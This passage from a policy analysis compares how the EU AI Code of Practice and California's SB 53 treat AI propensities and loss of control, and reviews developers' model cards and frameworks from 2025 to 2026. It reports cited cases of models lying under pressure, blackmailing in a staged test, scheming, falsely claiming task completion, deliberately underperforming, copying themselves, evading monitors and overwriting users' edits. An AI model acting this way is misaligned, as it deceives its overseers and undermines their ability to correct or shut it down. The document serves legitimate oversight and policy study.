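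There is a reasonable case for basing tiers on capability. A well-run capability test puts an upper limit on what a model could do under any instructions, whereas a model's propensities can change with the wording of a prompt or when the model recognizes that it is being tested. But capabilities keep rising, and once every new model can evade a monitor, a capability tier no longer distinguishes the models that do so from those that don't.

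The rest of Measure 4.1 partly makes up for this. Signatories must consider all the evidence from their analysis when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, so they cannot disregard an alarming propensity result even if no tier mentions it. They must also leave a safety margin for tests that understate the model's abilities and for safeguards that people or the model itself might get around. Measure 4.2 bars them from going ahead with the model until the risk is acceptable.

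In its framework, the signatory must also estimate, for every risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and give its assumptions. For loss of control, the company must estimate when it will have a model that is better able to escape its control than any it has now.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, proposed a more formal role for propensities at an earlier stage, when regulators decide which models pose a systemic risk. Vanschoren argues that high capability does not always mean high risk, and that a less capable model may still have dangerous tendencies. He recommends a "dual-trigger" system that would classify models by both their general capabilities and their results on safety benchmarks, which are standard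 tests for harmful behaviour.

To limit the cost, Vanschoren proposes starting with a cheap screening of all general-purpose models, mostly for capability but with some checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a capability threshold, showed warning signs or were meant for high-risk uses would go on to the more expensive safety benchmarks. A group of experts would update the tests as models improve.

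The proposal is weakest on loss of control. Vanschoren says evaluation in this area is at an early stage, and his one example of a benchmark for it is METR's time horizon, which measures capability as the length of task a model can complete on its own half of the time. He mentions a survey of 144 safety datasets, some of which cover power-seeking, but warns that language models wrote many such tests and that these can be unreliable. The study used the third draft of the Code and reflects Vanschoren's opinion, not the Commission's. It concerns how models are classified and would not have changed what developers report about them.

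### A full report for the AI Office and a summary for the public

The Code's reporting rules are stricter about propensities than its testing rules. Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to include a high-level description of the model's "architecture, capabilities, propensities, and affordances". The list uses "and" rather than "and/or", so a signatory cannot leave propensities out. The signatory must also explain how the model's propensities differ from those of its other models on the market and, under Measure 7.3, how it expects them to change in future versions.

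A "high-level description" could be short, but other parts of the report are more detailed than most system cards. Signatories include all evaluation results that help explain a risk, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples make it harder to present only flattering or only dramatic examples. OpenAI had acknowledged hand-picking the examples in its GPT-4 system card.

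Measure 7.2 requires signatories to report results and to justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A few cards published before July 2025 contained arguments of this kind, such as Google's explanation of its alert levels, but the Code requires one for every model that needs a full report.

Signatories send all this to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.7, the Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except for any that national security law requires. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards. It need not mention propensities, and the signatory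 can remove commercially sensitive material.

The measure does not specify when publication is necessary or who decides. A developer could argue for publication because outside researchers need to know how a model misbehaves to help prevent harm, or it could equally argue that the AI Office has the full report and nobody else needs it. CSET criticised the chapter for this and concluded that the limited disclosure greatly reduces public scrutiny.

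A signatory has fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one. Under Appendix 2, the existing model, called the safe reference model, must either have reached the market before the Code was published or have been through the full assessment, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not introduce any materially different scenario for the risk. It must score no higher on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. It must also have no known difference in propensities that could materially increase the risk.

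If a model meets these conditions, the signatory does not need outside evaluators for that risk and does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. A company's new flagship model will rarely qualify, because it usually scores higher than the last one. Smaller and cheaper versions are more likely to qualify.

The comparison is also stricter about capabilities than about propensities. The signatory must run benchmarks to show that capabilities have not risen, but it meets the propensity condition if it knows of no relevant difference. A developer that has done little propensity testing will know of few differences. Appendix 2 limits this loophole by requiring a wider safety margin where information is missing, but it does not require a propensity evaluation to obtain that information.

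### Evading control in SB 53

California's definition is narrower than the EU's. Under the statute, which AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few listed ways, one of which is evading "the control of its frontier developer or user."

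A model that copied itself to an outside server and did no damage there would have evaded control without causing a catastrophe in SB 53's sense, although the escape might show that a catastrophe was foreseeable. The escape would fit the Code's definition directly, because the developer could no longer reliably shut the model down. The words "single incident" also make SB 53 hard to apply to a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions and no single event does great harm.

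The statute's list also includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A developer could cover some loss-of-control scenarios under cyberattacks or autonomous crime, and a reader looking only for the phrase "evading control" would miss them.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law's disclosure section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), does not contain the word "propensity". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, *SB 53* (2025), describes even evading control as a capability, alongside expert help with weapons and autonomous crime.

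In the same analysis, the committee mostly cited evidence about how models behave: GPT-4's false claim to a hired worker that it was not a robot, the blackmail test in the Claude 4 card, and studies of models that copied themselves or cheated at chess. It noted that experts disagree about the danger, partly because the body of evidence is small, though growing. Developers' voluntary reports of misaligned behaviour thus helped make the case for a law whose thresholds concern what models can do.

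SB 53 comes closest to addressing propensity in its rule on internal use. A company's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The Code requires lighter checks throughout a model's development, but its Model Report is due only when the model goes on the EU market. SB 53 goes further here because its rule applies even if a company uses a powerful model for its own research for months before releasing it, or never releases it.

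The internal-use rule still leaves the method to the developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the bill sets no standards for the disclosures and only requires companies to explain "whether and how" they handle the risks. A company could describe its access controls and monitoring software without reporting whether any model had tried to get around them.

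### What California makes public

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

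The company can comply by putting this information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card", rather than writing a new one. A developer that already published detailed cards could meet the duty by adding a short summary, or perhaps only a cross-reference, to a card it would have published anyway.

Legislators also made the assessments of internal use confidential before they passed the bill. Large developers now send summaries of them to the Office of Emergency Services, whose staff may see them only if they have a specific need. The public can read a company's plans for managing a model that circumvents oversight during internal use, but not the results of the company's assessments.

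SB 53 has a separate category for deceptive models among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. It is the only provision of the law that depends on what a model has done of its own accord. It covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An incident can qualify without anyone being hurt, whereas the category called "loss of control" requires death or bodily injury.

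SB 53's definition of a reportable deception incident excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Neither the blackmail in Anthropic's staged test of Opus 4 nor Apollo's scheming results for o1 would count. Deception that staff noticed during ordinary internal work could count if it was serious enough. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of them, anonymised and aggregated, which may be too general to connect an incident with a particular model.

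The two texts send information to different readers and on different schedules.

| Information | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | AI Office, in full, within 5 business days of approval; a public summary if necessary | Public, with permitted redactions; material changes within 30 days |
| Risk assessment of a released model | AI Office, in full, by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report; a public summary if necessary | Public summary, by release |
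| Risk from internal use | AI Office, within the Model Report, where relevant to the model | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence, normally every 3 months |
| Serious incidents | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; 5 days if a model copies out its own weights | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

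### Complying without a propensity section

A developer could satisfy both the Code and SB 53 while publishing almost nothing about how its model tends to behave. Its framework might define one tier for evading control, based on tests of stealth and self-copying, and describe how the company monitors models used internally. Its system card might report that the new model falls below the tier, that an outside firm ran some of the tests, and that the company considers the risk acceptable. The developer would send a description of the model's propensities to the AI Office and a summary of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, but the public would see neither.

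The Code's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations gives signatories good reason to run propensity tests, and Measure 7.1 obliges them to describe propensities, but both duties require only a report to the AI Office, not publication. A model or system card without a propensity section is therefore weak evidence that the developer ran no such tests. A developer that does publish such a section has gone beyond what the Code or SB 53 plainly requires, although it may have written the material for the AI Office first and then decided to release it.

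SB 53 could still bind a developer through its own commitments. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and its transparency report must summarise the assessments it makes under that framework. If the framework commits the company to testing whether its models resist correction, and the company treats this as part of assessing catastrophic risk, it must publish a summary of the results. These requirements give a cautious company a reason to include fewer commitments in its framework.

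SB 53's ban on false statements could have a similar effect. Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless they made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that companies would respond by talking about such risks less. Tlevin replied that they cannot stay silent, because the law also requires them to publish summaries. That answer works for the required summaries, but less well for an optional chapter on a model's honesty or goals, which a company can omit to avoid legal risk. The good-faith exception makes that risk small, however.

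Developers will likely face more pressure to discuss propensities as models improve. Once a model can hide its actions or copy itself, a developer will find it harder to give the detailed justification the Code requires without evidence that the model rarely tries to do either. Even then, the developer could base its justification on safeguards. For example, it could show that its monitors catch nearly every staged escape attempt, without reporting how often the model tries to escape unprompted.

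## August to December 2025: the first model documents after the Code

From 2 August 2025, signatories of the Code had to submit frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office, although the Office could not yet fine them. SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026. Documents from these five months are therefore the best place to look for an effect of the Code alone, although those published after Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in late September may also reflect preparation for that law.

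### xAI's first model card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. On 20 August the company published a card for the model and a new safety framework. It was xAI's first model card, so any result in it was new by the company's own standard.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has a section on "concerning propensities", at the same level as its sections on misuse and dangerous capabilities. xAI wrote that it wanted to reduce tendencies that might make Grok 4 hard to control, and gave deception, power-seeking, manipulation and bias as examples. It tested for lying, political bias and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. On MASK, a test of honesty, Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases. Its accuracy changed by 7% on average when a user suggested a wrong answer, and it scored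 0.36 for political bias on a scale from 0 to 1.

xAI reported no test of power-seeking or of resistance to shutdown, and political bias has little to do with control. It nevertheless concluded that Grok 4 posed a low risk of loss of control.

The August update to xAI's framework may have been a response to the Code, to an earlier promise, or to both. xAI had signed the Safety and Security chapter, its duties under the chapter had begun 18 days earlier, and it noted in the card that customers in the EU could use the tested versions. But in its *RMF Draft* (2025), from February, xAI had already promised to update the framework within three months, so the August version was about three months late.

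The February draft also named loss of control as one of two major categories of risk, alongside malicious use. xAI was using the term five months before the final Code, though drafts of the Code already existed. None of the four model cards that xAI published from August to November mentions the Code, but when xAI (2026) took its list of risks from the Code the following June, it said so in a footnote.

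### What MASK measures

xAI's August framework set a numerical limit for loss of control. The company would accept the risk of deploying a model if the model's dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark was below 50%.

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a test designed to separate honesty from accuracy (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *The MASK Benchmark*). A model that has a fact wrong will make false statements without lying, but many earlier tests counted such mistakes as dishonesty. As a result, models appeared to become more honest on those tests simply because they knew more.

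Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and that the speaker intends the listener to accept. They treat a language model's "belief" as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards another one. They then test whether what the model says under pressure differs from that answer.

In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo who must persuade tourists that a visit is unmissable. A tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers separately ask the model the same question without giving it a role. The model has lied if it tells the tourist that the zoo has mammoths but tells the testers that it doesn't.

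The testers ask the neutral question three times, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no question. A second model reduces each response to a definite claim, and a program compares the claims. The result does not count as a lie if the tested model dodges the question under pressure or answers the neutral questions inconsistently. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time.

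*The MASK Benchmark* covers 30 models and reports lying rates for ten of them, from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest. Honesty on MASK therefore does not simply follow from general ability, which makes the benchmark a real propensity evaluation.

xAI's limit was a lenient one. Eight of the ten models in the published list would have passed, and the two failures were DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's own Grok 2. The comparison is approximate because Ren and colleagues used 1,500 questions and xAI used the 1,000 public ones.

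### How xAI applied its limit

In the framework, xAI (2025) called exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It divided the risk into abilities and tendencies. Some abilities that a model would need to escape, such as hacking well enough to copy itself across servers or prevent a shutdown, overlap with misuse, and xAI tracked them under misuse. It measured the tendencies separately, with MASK and the sycophancy test. xAI said that its models did not show high levels of these tendencies in real use, but it gave no figures.

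Measure 4.1 of the Code requires tiers based on capabilities and allows signatories to add propensities, but xAI's only threshold for loss of control was based on a propensity. If xAI had written its framework mainly to satisfy the Code, it would probably have set a capability threshold for hacking or self-copying first.

The Future of Life Institute compared company frameworks with the Code and noted that xAI had not linked the threshold to any threat scenario or particular safeguard. The two safeguards xAI listed against loss of control were training its models to be controllable and instructing them not to deceive. xAI did not say how either would change if a model scored badly.

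xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reports a high dishonesty rate of 71.9% on the MASK test for a new model that writes and edits software. Later models had mixed results on the same test.

| Model and date of card | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Below xAI's limit of 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 20 August | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1, 26 August | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast with reasoning, 19 September | 47% | Yes |
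| Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, 19 September | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 with reasoning, 17 November | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 without reasoning, 17 November | 46% | Yes |

xAI did not mention in the Grok Code Fast 1 card that the model had exceeded the limit. It said the result was no serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also pointed to the model's dangerous capabilities, which were weaker than Grok 4's. The second reason has some force, since a weak model is less able to escape. The first is hard to accept, because a coding agent runs commands and changes files, which gives it more opportunity to evade control than a chatbot has. The framework made no exception for coding models either.

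The same card includes a result that bears more directly on control, though xAI counted it under misuse. xAI tested whether hostile instructions could divert the model from its assigned task. The attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) contradicts itself about the company's safeguard. In wording almost identical to that of the Grok 4 card, xAI says that it instructs the model to be honest, but a few paragraphs later it says that the deployed instructions contain no explicit direction to avoid deception. Adding such a direction lowered the dishonesty rate to 21% with reasoning and 54% without, so the version without reasoning would still have exceeded the limit. xAI again concluded that the risk of loss of control was low.

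xAI trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and reported that this reduced lying. But in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), both versions of the model lied more often than Grok 4 had, and the sycophancy rate rose from 7% to 19% with reasoning and 23% without. The card does not explain the increases. It also does not use the term "loss of control", although xAI kept the section on concerning propensities. By the following April, "loss of control" was the title of a main section in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

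xAI's reporting was new in August, when it published its first figures on propensity. The three later cards repeat tests from the Grok 4 card, two of them covering fewer propensities, and count as unchanged.

### Lying under pressure as a proxy for loss of control

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Stein-Perlman is most concerned about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while behaving well enough for people to trust and deploy it. Such a model would have good reason to pass an honesty test, so a good score cannot distinguish it from a safe model.

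MASK also applies the wrong kind of pressure for this purpose. If the zoo's marketing assistant lies, it does so because its instructions push it towards a particular answer. The test therefore measures whether a model puts helpfulness before honesty, not whether it would act against its developer for reasons of its own. xAI's account of Grok Code Fast 1 supports this reading. The company suggested that the model's high dishonesty rate came partly from training it to answer every request that did not show clear criminal intent. If so, obedience was part of the reason the model failed the test for loss of control.

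Stein-Perlman considered the 50% limit far too high even if MASK measured something relevant. The limit is also more lenient than it sounds, because evasions and refusals do not count as lies. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%, and the rest were evasions and other outcomes.

One commenter on the post doubted that models take the scenarios seriously, since a model knows that it is an AI and does not work at a zoo. xAI had conceded in its framework that a model may change its behaviour if it can recognise a test. It said it was working on more realistic tests and planned to add further thresholds.

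A week after first publishing the criticism, Stein-Perlman wrote that xAI had not replied. xAI's use of MASK can be defended, though. People supervise a model partly by asking it what it has done, and this is harder if its answers depend on what someone has pressed it to say. xAI made this argument briefly when it wrote that deception and sycophancy may raise the risk of losing control. MASK is also public and repeatable. And because xAI set a numerical limit, outsiders could see that it had broken its own rule, which they could not have done with a vaguer commitment.

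This defence justifies including MASK among several tests but not using it as the only threshold, because a model could tell the truth whenever anyone asks and still resist being shut down. Stein-Perlman preferred audits that search a model for hidden goals, an approach associated with Anthropic, and safeguards that would hold even if the model were working against its developer, which Google DeepMind had included in its plans. Stein-Perlman also accepted that the current risk was very small, because models still lacked the abilities needed to do serious harm.

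### OpenAI's card for a coding agent

OpenAI had years of outside testing before the Code took effect, so it had more existing practice that it could repeat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published on 18 November, covers a model built to write software over very long sessions. Most of the card concerns capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. OpenAI does not name the Code or use the term "loss of control" in it.

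The results on scheming are in one section at the end, headed "Research category update: sandbagging". Apollo Research tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for deception, scheming and sabotage, and found its tendency to scheme comparable to that of other recent models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August. The model sometimes falsified data, broke rules, pretended to have finished a task or denied what it had done. On certain tasks, it falsely reported completion and deliberately underperformed more often than GPT-5 did. Apollo still thought the model was probably not capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming.

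OpenAI gave no rates for any of this. It had included them in the o1 card but had already dropped them by the o3 card. Readers of the November card can tell that some rates rose, but not whether they rose from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 40%. Apollo's section gives the same kind of information as it did in the o3 card, and OpenAI's reporting on scheming remained less informative than it had been in the o1 card, before the Code.

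METR made a more substantial contribution by examining "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people and evades attempts to shut it down. This is very close to what the Code calls loss of control, although METR and OpenAI used a different name. ARC had tested GPT-4 for similar abilities in 2023.

METR based its conclusion about rogue replication on the length of tasks the models could complete. It estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes (with a margin of error from 1 hour and 15 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes), up from 2 hours and 15 minutes for GPT-5. If progress continued at the same pace, OpenAI's models would be unlikely to reach 20 hours within the next six months. METR thought even 20 hours would be too little for rogue replication,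 because it seemed to require much harder work than the test tasks and because such tests had tended to overstate what models could do in practice.

METR also considered how the estimate might be wrong. It did not believe that the test had become too easy to register improvement, or that the model had distorted the results through sabotage or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI confirmed that METR was not missing any important information. METR said the conclusion would not hold if progress suddenly accelerated.

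This argument is new compared with the o3 card, in which OpenAI reported METR's time estimate and examples of cheating. It also resembles the justification that the Code requires in a Model Report. But METR had already reached the same conclusion about models similar to GPT-5, and it had been studying such dangers for its own reasons. The argument also rests on the model's capability, so it would be equally sound however often the model tried to escape.

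OpenAI added one new propensity evaluation of its own, which tests whether the model preserves a user's changes. It appears in the part of the card about protecting users' data. Earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions, such as deleting files or discarding work, when they encountered a user's edits. Before building the test, OpenAI trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone.

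A model that overwrites its user's decisions is, in a small way, escaping that user's control. OpenAI did not make this connection or place the test near the results on scheming. The evidence was new, but the card did not describe it in the Code's terms, so a search for those terms would miss it.

### Frameworks at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Google DeepMind published version 3 of its framework on 22 September. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research and misalignment. Harmful manipulation was a new category, and Google labelled the threshold for it exploratory. With this addition, Google's list included something close to each of the four risks that the Code requires signatories to consider.

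Google had signed the Code and made the change about two months after the final text appeared. The Code may have prompted the change, but the timing alone doesn't establish this, because Google was also revising its thresholds for AI research, which the Code doesn't list as a separate risk.

Version 3 of Google's framework is largely unchanged on loss of control, and its new material concerns a different risk. Google kept its two levels of "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model could work against its overseers. At the first level, Google would use automated monitoring of the model. It was still developing an approach for the second. The institute's reviewers praised Google for adding misalignment to its framework, but Google had already quoted both levels in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card months before the Code was final.

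The framework does not show how Google would report on a model under the new version. Google's next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, came out after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November, so the institute assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When the institute made its comparison, Anthropic was still using a framework from May 2025 and OpenAI one from April 2025. Anthropic had considered adding highly persuasive models to its framework but decided that the subject was not yet well enough understood. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy as a research subject but set no threshold for it. Its framework also gave examples of safeguards against a misaligned model, so it covered more than a list of its risk categories would suggest.

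Both frameworks were therefore unchanged on loss of control four months after the Code, even though both companies had signed it. This finding does not apply to Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 or to its pilot report on the risk of sabotage. Anthropic had published its evidence on propensity in the system card since May, and could add to it without changing the framework.

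### Two outside assessments

A developer can leave its framework unchanged because it already meets the standard. Two assessments from late 2025 make this explanation unlikely.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. They published all 780 scores, with quotations and their reasoning for each.

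Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies lost many points by not doing something a competitor already did.

Stelling and colleagues called the measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". The criteria required safeguards that companies would apply, but companies typically described open research directions instead. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. The Code addresses this last weakness by requiring open-ended testing.

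These percentages measure companies' written commitments, which a company might exceed or fail to meet. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that the scoring involved judgement. They also used a standard from much older industries, so low scores were unsurprising. Their finding on loss of control is more useful than the totals because it identifies a specific gap.

The Future of Life Institute's winter index, published in December, covered more than frameworks. The institute collected public documents on eight companies, sent the companies a survey, which five answered, and organised the evidence under 35 indicators. Eight experts then graded the companies in six areas. For each area, the institute showed the experts the relevant commitments in the Code as background rather than as grading criteria.

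Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each received a D in the area that includes plans for keeping advanced AI under control, and the other five companies failed. The experts found no credible plan for preventing loss of control at any of the eight, and no published estimate of how likely a company's future systems were to escape control. They noted that xAI and Meta had frameworks but had not committed to monitoring their own models for misalignment during internal use.

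The experts also judged that companies fell short of the Code on independent oversight. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI acknowledged that they restricted what outside evaluators could publish before a release, and Google DeepMind said it paid its evaluators. Such payment is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement that evaluators be financially independent, though it does not by itself make a test unreliable.

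The two assessments are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and the institute's own experts used SaferAI's indicators to grade frameworks.

Those grades allow a rough comparison over time, though small changes mean little because the panel gained two members between July and December. Google DeepMind's framework rose from a D+ in July to a C+ in December, after the company published version 3. xAI's stayed at D+, even though the company replaced its draft with a finished framework and a numerical limit. The experts' reason for xAI's grade was that the thresholds did not clearly influence its decisions about deployment.

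## December 2025 to June 2026: separate frameworks written for compliance

On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second safety policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI similarly split its policies in May 2026, while Google and Meta revised their existing frameworks.

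Stelling and colleagues observed in December that new laws increasingly use frameworks to hold companies to account. This gives companies a reason to separate the commitments they make for legal compliance from their other commitments. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so if it has only one policy, every ambition in it may become a legal duty. With a separate compliance framework, the company can meet the law's requirements and still revise its other policy as it likes.

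Anthropic gave a different reason, writing in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it wanted to keep the policy focused on its central measures rather than "expand it to address every obligation we face". When it announced the compliance framework, Anthropic said the voluntary policy would continue to describe best practice, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

### Anthropic's two policies

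Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy set very different thresholds for harm. The Future of Life Institute describes the March 2026 version of the compliance framework as covering risks of more than 50 deaths from one incident or $1 billion in financial damage, close to the figures in SB 53. Version 3 of the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence. If a model escaped its developer's control and caused 200 deaths, the event would meet the compliance framework's threshold but probably not the voluntary policy's.

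In December, Anthropic listed cyberattacks, weapons, and "AI sabotage and loss of control" as the risks in its compliance framework. By March it had added harmful manipulation. It probably did so because of the Code, since SB 53 does not mention manipulation. Anthropic had said from the start that the framework would serve other regulations as well as SB 53.

The compliance framework has two tiers for sabotage and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute calls them capability thresholds and reports that they depend on a model's autonomy, the sophistication of its deception and its potential for unsanctioned action. The tiers cover "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" and "automated R&D in key domains", which are also the names of two thresholds in version 3 of the voluntary policy.

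In that policy, Anthropic says a model reaches the sabotage threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and hide what it is doing. The concern is that such a model, if directed towards sabotage, could make a later global catastrophe much more likely. For example, a model that an AI company uses for its own research might alter its successor's training or the evidence staff use to judge whether the successor is safe.

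This threshold depends on a model's abilities and the setting in which people use it, not on whether the model is inclined to commit sabotage. The threshold for automated research also concerns ability. Anthropic will apply it when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

Propensity matters at the next step, when a developer has to argue that a model above the sabotage threshold is safe. Anthropic says the argument can at first be simple and rely on what the model cannot do. As sabotage becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need some combination of tight limits on the model's access, monitoring, tests of its abilities, and evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users.

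Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry. It expects to meet the standard for sabotage but does not guarantee it, because future models may be able to detect and manipulate tests. Anthropic itself plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities and propensities, how it monitors them and the overall level of risk. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it will explain how that model's capabilities and propensities change the analysis.

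Version 3 includes propensity in a recurring risk assessment, whereas Anthropic's earlier policy did not require the evidence on propensity that the company published in its system cards. However, Anthropic describes this policy as voluntary, and the tiers in its separate compliance framework are no closer to measuring how often a model misbehaves.

Anthropic lists both policies under a single heading on its page of voluntary commitments, even though one was written for compliance. The compliance framework mainly covers models that Anthropic has released. It also covers some internal uses, but the company said in March that it was still developing separate processes for other internal uses.

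### Tracing the wording with METR's template

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer. METR released one version in August, after the final Code but before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and updated it in November to include the California law. Comparing the two versions can help identify which parts of a framework come from SB 53.

Both versions use the same definition of loss of control, taken almost word for word from the Code, including the list of possible causes. The template also follows the Code's rules for tiers.

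In footnotes to the November version, METR traces several passages to SB 53. In one passage, the developer promises to build national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework. Another adds that, when looking for further risks, the developer should ask whether the model's actions would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done them. METR also notes that SB 53, like the Code, calls for thresholds. The November version has a new section on reports about internal use, which matches a duty in SB 53 that the Code handles differently.

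The tiers themselves come from neither text, and METR warns readers that the Code does not prescribe them. It changed them considerably between August and November:

| Part of the template | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tier | Completes, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts at least 8 hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed | The same, but with projects of at least 40 hours |
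| Security required for that tier | Protection against most malicious attackers (level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND) | Level 4 or higher on the same scale |
| Sabotage tier | A list of unacceptable outcomes, such as a model copying itself out or defeating its monitors | A similar list, plus signs that a model has reached the tier, such as completing 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time |

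The higher figure for research projects shows how much freedom a developer has under the Code. Although the Code had not changed, a model that could complete 10-hour projects would have reached the tier in August but would not have reached it on that measure in November.

METR also relabelled examples of how control might fail, such as a model hiding its abilities during tests or a model corrupting the training of its successor. In August it sorted the examples under "Automated AI R&D" and "Deceptive alignment". In November it put nearly the same examples under one heading, "Loss of control".

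The template gives propensity a limited role. METR lists propensities a developer should consider and recommends training methods that reduce a model's tendency to sabotage. But the evaluations it suggests for loss of control measure abilities, such as self-replication and stealth, or how much a company's own work depends on AI. A developer that copied the template could mention propensities without testing for any. METR does not recommend copying the template uncritically, and says it does not believe the November version is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

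### OpenAI's legal tiers

OpenAI (2026) announced its own compliance document on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. By then, a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, had depended on the wording of the company's existing policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said that framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies its relevant parts to particular legal duties.

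OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller framework that OpenAI has to give the AI Office.

OpenAI assembled its definition of loss of control from the two legal texts. It takes being unable to "direct, modify, or shut down a model" from the Code. It adds two kinds of behavior that SB 53 lists separately, a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user" and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI's category is therefore broader than either text's.

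The tiers for weapons and cyberattacks are mostly relabelled. Tiers 2 and 3 in the new document nearly repeat the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of the Preparedness Framework, as quoted in METR's comparison of frameworks. OpenAI could not do the same for most of loss of control, because its older framework had a threshold only for AI self-improvement. It wrote three new tiers:

| Tier | Ability to carry out work | Ability to deceive or avoid oversight |
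|---|---|---|
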